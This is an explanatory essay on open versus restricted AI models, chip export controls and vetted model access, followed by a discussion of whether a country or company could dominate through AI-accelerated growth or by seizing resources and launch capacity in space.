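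In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, a major Chinese developer of open models, had delayed releases because it could get fewer chips. If that is right, American control over chips is already slowing the supply of free models, including to American companies.

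The House chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They would pair these bans with a national programme to build American open models, using public computing power and lawful access to leading closed models for training. Uren thinks this programme is the report's best idea but finds the report's account of the security risks vague, since any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. Companies would have fewer alternatives if the bans took effect before the American models were available.

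### The safety case for restriction

The strongest reason to restrict open models is that criminals can download them too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI tested Zhipu's GLM 5.3 on security fixes that the Firefox browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

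Misuse of open models could be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because engineers can often repair software within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months or longer. Delaying the release of a dangerous model may therefore be more valuable in biology. Open models are a reliable exit because nobody can take them back, but this also means that a developer cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

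Konwinski accepts that these dangers are real but replies that restriction gives a few companies power over everyone else. He also thinks it makes AI less safe, because fewer independent researchers can look for faults. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. The companies that favour restrictions may sincerely fear misuse, but they would also gain from having fewer competitors.

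Neither side can rely on restriction working for long. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Build an American Third-Path for AI*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders some time, if they have access to it and use the time to fix their systems. It helps much less if open models catch up before defenders finish. Preventing open models from catching up would take an agreement that included China, and governments able to enforce it would gain considerable power over AI.

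### Vetted access and other compromises

Companies can give a dangerous model to some outsiders without publishing its weights. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to the public, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets defenders use the model's full abilities, but Anthropic still decides which organisations count as defenders.

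Published rules would limit that discretion. Applicants would know what evidence they needed, receive a decision with reasons by a fixed date, and could appeal to someone the company did not employ. A company following these rules could not secretly give some users worse answers, which Anthropic's abandoned policy allowed. In Hirschman's terms, an appeal gives people a voice in how the company treats them. This matters most to people who need the best model and have no equally good alternative.

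Applications from start-ups and researchers who want to build a rival model would be the hardest to judge, because the company has a commercial reason to refuse them and may also have a safety reason. An independent reviewer would need to see the safety evidence to tell which reason was behind a refusal. If the reviewer were a government agency, it would gain influence over who could use advanced AI, so its decisions would need to be open to challenge in court.

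## Unclaimed resources as a prize for the strongest

An open frontier concentrates power if whoever arrives first can keep what nobody owns. In much of Latin America, those already in power took the frontier for themselves, which made them stronger. The largest unclaimed resources today are in space, which only a few governments and companies can reach.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers two ways a country could come to produce almost everything in the world without attacking anyone. Its economy might grow faster the larger it became, or it might take resources that nobody had claimed. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop such a country.

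### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one's share of their combined output stays the same. Davidson expects steady growth to end after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend, so growth would keep speeding up.

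He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. At first the larger grows by 6% a year and the smaller by 4%. After 10 years they produce 150 and 67, and the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 69%. After 16 years they produce 1,500 and 111, and its share is 93%.

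Less than a year later, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before shortages of energy or materials slow growth. Davidson thinks that for one country to produce nearly everything, output would have to double every couple of years, and that the best possible technology might allow it to double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

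### Trade, supply chains and copying

The equation treats each country as growing alone, but countries that trade can grow together as one larger economy. Suppose the largest country produces 40 units and three others produce 20 each. If none of them trade, the largest country has 56% of world output after 16 years. If the other three trade freely with each other and grow like a single economy of 60, the largest country has only 7%.

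Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. (A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if US output became eight times larger relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a bloc.

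No country is self-sufficient, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to learn to make the machines it now gets from ASML before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the other side would suffer too. If a sudden break cut everyone's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That country might also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. With growth this fast, it might be willing to lose a few weeks of output to gain dominance. In this case the strongest country has the exit option, which weakens everyone else's bargaining position.

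The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries can copy technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others invented. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how performance improved with more computing made similar models much easier to build. A buyer can also take apart any chip or robot it imports to learn how it works.

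Copying would be especially hard to prevent if the leading country needed foreign factories. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots with German machines. American AI companies would compete for this business, and the first robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making these profitable sales, and some customers might then turn to Chinese AI.

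Open Chinese models trail the best American ones by a few months, which suggests that software is hard to keep from rivals. Hardware spreads more slowly. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage is more durable than a few months' lead in research.

Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort. So might a bloc of American allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, and existing export controls on chips are a step in this direction.

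Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, since they could be left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country need not worry about it because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. But that government would then have even more power over its own citizens.

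### Taking what nobody owns

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that collected much of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined, even if it started with an ordinary share of the world economy. Davidson also counts the high seas and patents as unclaimed resources, but they are tiny by comparison.

The effect on power depends on how countries divide these resources. Suppose the leader holds 25% of Earth's resources but produces 60% of world output because it has better technology. Suppose also that the other countries eventually catch up, after which each country's output depends only on its resources. The table shows the leader's long-run share.

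| Who takes the resources in space | Leader's share of output now | Leader's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 25% |
| Each country, in proportion to its output | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly the leader, which takes 95% | 60% | 95% |

Dividing space in proportion to output makes a temporary lead permanent, because the leader keeps the resources after others have copied its technology. The division still looks fair, since nobody's share changes at the time. If the first to arrive can instead take most of the resources, shares also become much more unequal. Davidson does not decide which of these is more likely. Other countries would have good reason to resist a leader that was trying to take everything, unless it could convince them that it would respect their independence.

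### Whether a company could do it

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

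The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company could not simply buy it. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and has nine months left before it loses its lead. If the machines double every month, it ends with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. If they double once a year, it ends the nine months with only $1.7 trillion.

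Davidson himself estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI. He later added that the company might have much more capable AI by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely because the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene. But a company could keep its technology secret more easily than a country could, since its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors.

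### Control of the way into space

Anyone who wants resources in space must first launch equipment from Earth, and SpaceX dominates that business. It carries out five of every six American launches, according to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX's new Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity.

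Starship first put satellites into orbit on 28 September 2026. Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* puts Starship's target cost at $100 to $500 per kilogram, compared with about $3,250 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and China's Long March 5. In its scenario for about 2030, Starship flies at least 300 times a year. At 100 tonnes each, 300 flights would carry 30,000 tonnes, while 20 Long March 5 flights would carry 500 tonnes.

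This comparison leaves out China's other rockets and assumes that SpaceX meets its targets, including routine reuse of both parts of Starship. China is also learning to reuse rockets. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) notes that a Chinese state company recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time this summer, and the start-up LandSpace recovered one a few weeks later. SpaceX first did this in 2015, which gives it a large lead of about ten years, but the lead would be permanent only if SpaceX used it to keep others out.

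Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, consider how a leader could try to shut out rivals by filling the most useful orbits with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. They calculate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5% to 7% of a $1 trillion programme. Few governments would give up on space because of an increase that small.

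Alternatively, the leader could shoot down other countries' rockets as they took off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system of armed satellites able to attempt this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this, as its planned missile defence system, Golden Dome, would have similar abilities and has an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over the same period.

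The estimate covers today's fixed launch sites, so a rival could raise the cost by building more. Satellites in low orbit also move at more than 7 kilometres a second, so each spends little time above any one place. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* concludes that continuous coverage of even a small region would take thousands of interceptors. According to Aviation Week, the defence analyst Todd Harrison similarly says that only a few interceptors would be in range of the most likely launch sites at any moment. If 20 were in range and each hit a different rocket, a rival that launched 21 at once would get one through.

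Rivals could also attack the system itself with anti-satellite weapons, ground-based lasers, jamming or hacking. They could strike the leader's launch sites or threaten war on Earth. Russia and China seem to be preparing for something like this. The Space Review describes documents, revealed in July, in which the two countries planned weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which one Chinese presentation called a "space blockade". *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) recounts that the United States confirmed in September that it has weapons in orbit.

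A weaker country might try to deny space to everyone by filling orbits with debris. Moorhouse doubts that even 100 Starships' worth of debris would stop a well-funded rival, because shielding would protect many spacecraft.

Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance that space gives one actor complete dominance through such a lock-out, about an 85% chance that it gives one actor a large lead from which others could still recover, and a 10% chance that power in space reflects power on Earth. These figures are judgments, and the 5% depends on whether a government would shoot down a nuclear-armed rival's rockets. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to do so but refrain from using it.

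### What a head start is worth

Even without weapons, the first country to build industry in space might stay ahead. A rival that starts a year late would have half as many machines if their number doubles every year, but less than one four-thousandth as many if it doubles every month. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often assume an advantage in moving first without defining it. Here the advantage depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody knows.

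Jordan Stone, who has debated the point with Davidson online, describes three stages of competition, first for Earth's resources, then for the Sun's energy and finally for other stars. In the second stage, a company might mine asteroids, turn the material into solar panels and use their power to mine more. Stone estimates that the panels would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million.

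Davidson suspected the contest might be over before then. He thought output on Earth could still grow so much that one country might become dominant without leaving the planet. Stone accepted that the two arguments were similar but thought space might add other advantages, such as the chance to shut others out.

Another participant objected that anyone able to build self-replicating machines in space could also build them on Earth. Countries with that technology would see rivals growing quickly and would not wait a year to begin. The objection is strong if several countries reach the technology at about the same time, which is likely because they can copy each other. It is weaker if only one of them has cheap rockets.

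### What the law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the treaty, which seems at first to rule out a land grab.

The Outer Space Treaty does not make clear who owns material mined in space. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar ones. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* summarises the American position as letting miners own the pieces they extract but not the whole asteroid. It traces the idea partly to John Locke, who thought people came to own natural things by working on them. Supporters compare this kind of ownership to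 fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

The comparison works for a company that takes a few tonnes from an asteroid. It fails if machines can take the whole asteroid apart, because the company then owns everything that was there without having claimed the asteroid. Sunlight raises the same problem. A company can put solar panels in orbit around the Sun without owning any territory, but nobody behind them can use the light they absorb.

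Davies, Francois and Polanco point out in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* that the treaty also does not cover private security forces. A company could guard a site it did not legally own.

Phenomenal World (2026) argues that early American dominance gave private satellite companies lasting advantages in the use of orbits and radio frequencies. An operator that has filled an orbit with satellites is hard to move, even though no one owns the orbit.

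Unclear rules also favour whoever is already there. When the United States opened land in Oklahoma to settlers in 1889, some people already in the area with permission claimed plots before the official start. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* reports that the land office had recorded about 5,000 disputed claims by 1892. The government usually cancelled the early claims, and a court could send someone to remove the claimants, but many used or sold the land while their cases dragged on.

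### Waiting, or agreeing on shares in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists races for resources in space among the challenges of rapid AI progress. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale extraction so that force or accident doesn't decide who gets the resources. Countries could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them.

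The restrictions could also begin only when they are needed, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easier to accept a limit that doesn't affect them yet. But that threshold may be close, since Forethought estimates that the space industry already makes up about 0.6% of the world economy. Most of this comes from services such as communications and navigation, so a limit aimed at mining would need a more specific trigger.

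MacAskill also suggests making new rules temporary. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This approach works less well when the rules govern resources, because any mining a company does on an asteroid during the interim period can't be undone.

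In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours doubts that a long delay is feasible, because too many companies and governments with reasons to press ahead would have to agree to it. It thinks a more promising approach is to decide now how to settle disputes or divide property later.

Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, which is a reason to divide unclaimed resources in space early. If two countries each think they have an even chance of winning a race, both may accept half of the prize to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Once one is clearly ahead, it has no reason to accept half. The United States' lead in rockets has already made an equal split harder to negotiate, although uncertainty about who will lead in AI and robotics leaves some room for a deal.

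A leading country might also abandon an agreement once it had grown strong enough to do so. Any country can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice. If machines in space doubled every month, a year would be long enough to decide the contest for resources there.

### Whether abundance would keep the peace

The hopeful view is that space has so many resources that nobody needs to fight over them. Even 1% of the Sun's energy is more than ten million times what reaches Earth. A hundred countries could each have that share and give their people almost anything energy can provide.

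Sharing should also appeal to a leading country that isn't sure of winning. MacAskill compares having 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The average amount is the same, but the extra fifth adds little for a country that already has more than it can use, while getting nothing would be a disaster. A war would also destroy some of what the two sides were fighting over.

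This reasoning works well if countries want resources to live comfortably. It is weaker if they want security, which depends on how strong a country is compared with its rivals. A country whose share of the Sun's energy rises from 50% to 80% may gain no comfort but a great deal of military power, and its rival has reason to fear the change. Some leaders might also have ambitions that no amount of resources would satisfy, such as settling as many stars as possible.

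A leader also becomes less willing to share as it grows more confident. If a leader had a 99% chance of taking everything, MacAskill's comparison would justify offering its rivals only about 1%. The rivals would be rich by today's standards, but they could keep their share only as long as the leader let them. If they had to hire the leader's rockets to reach their share, the leader could take it back by refusing to launch.
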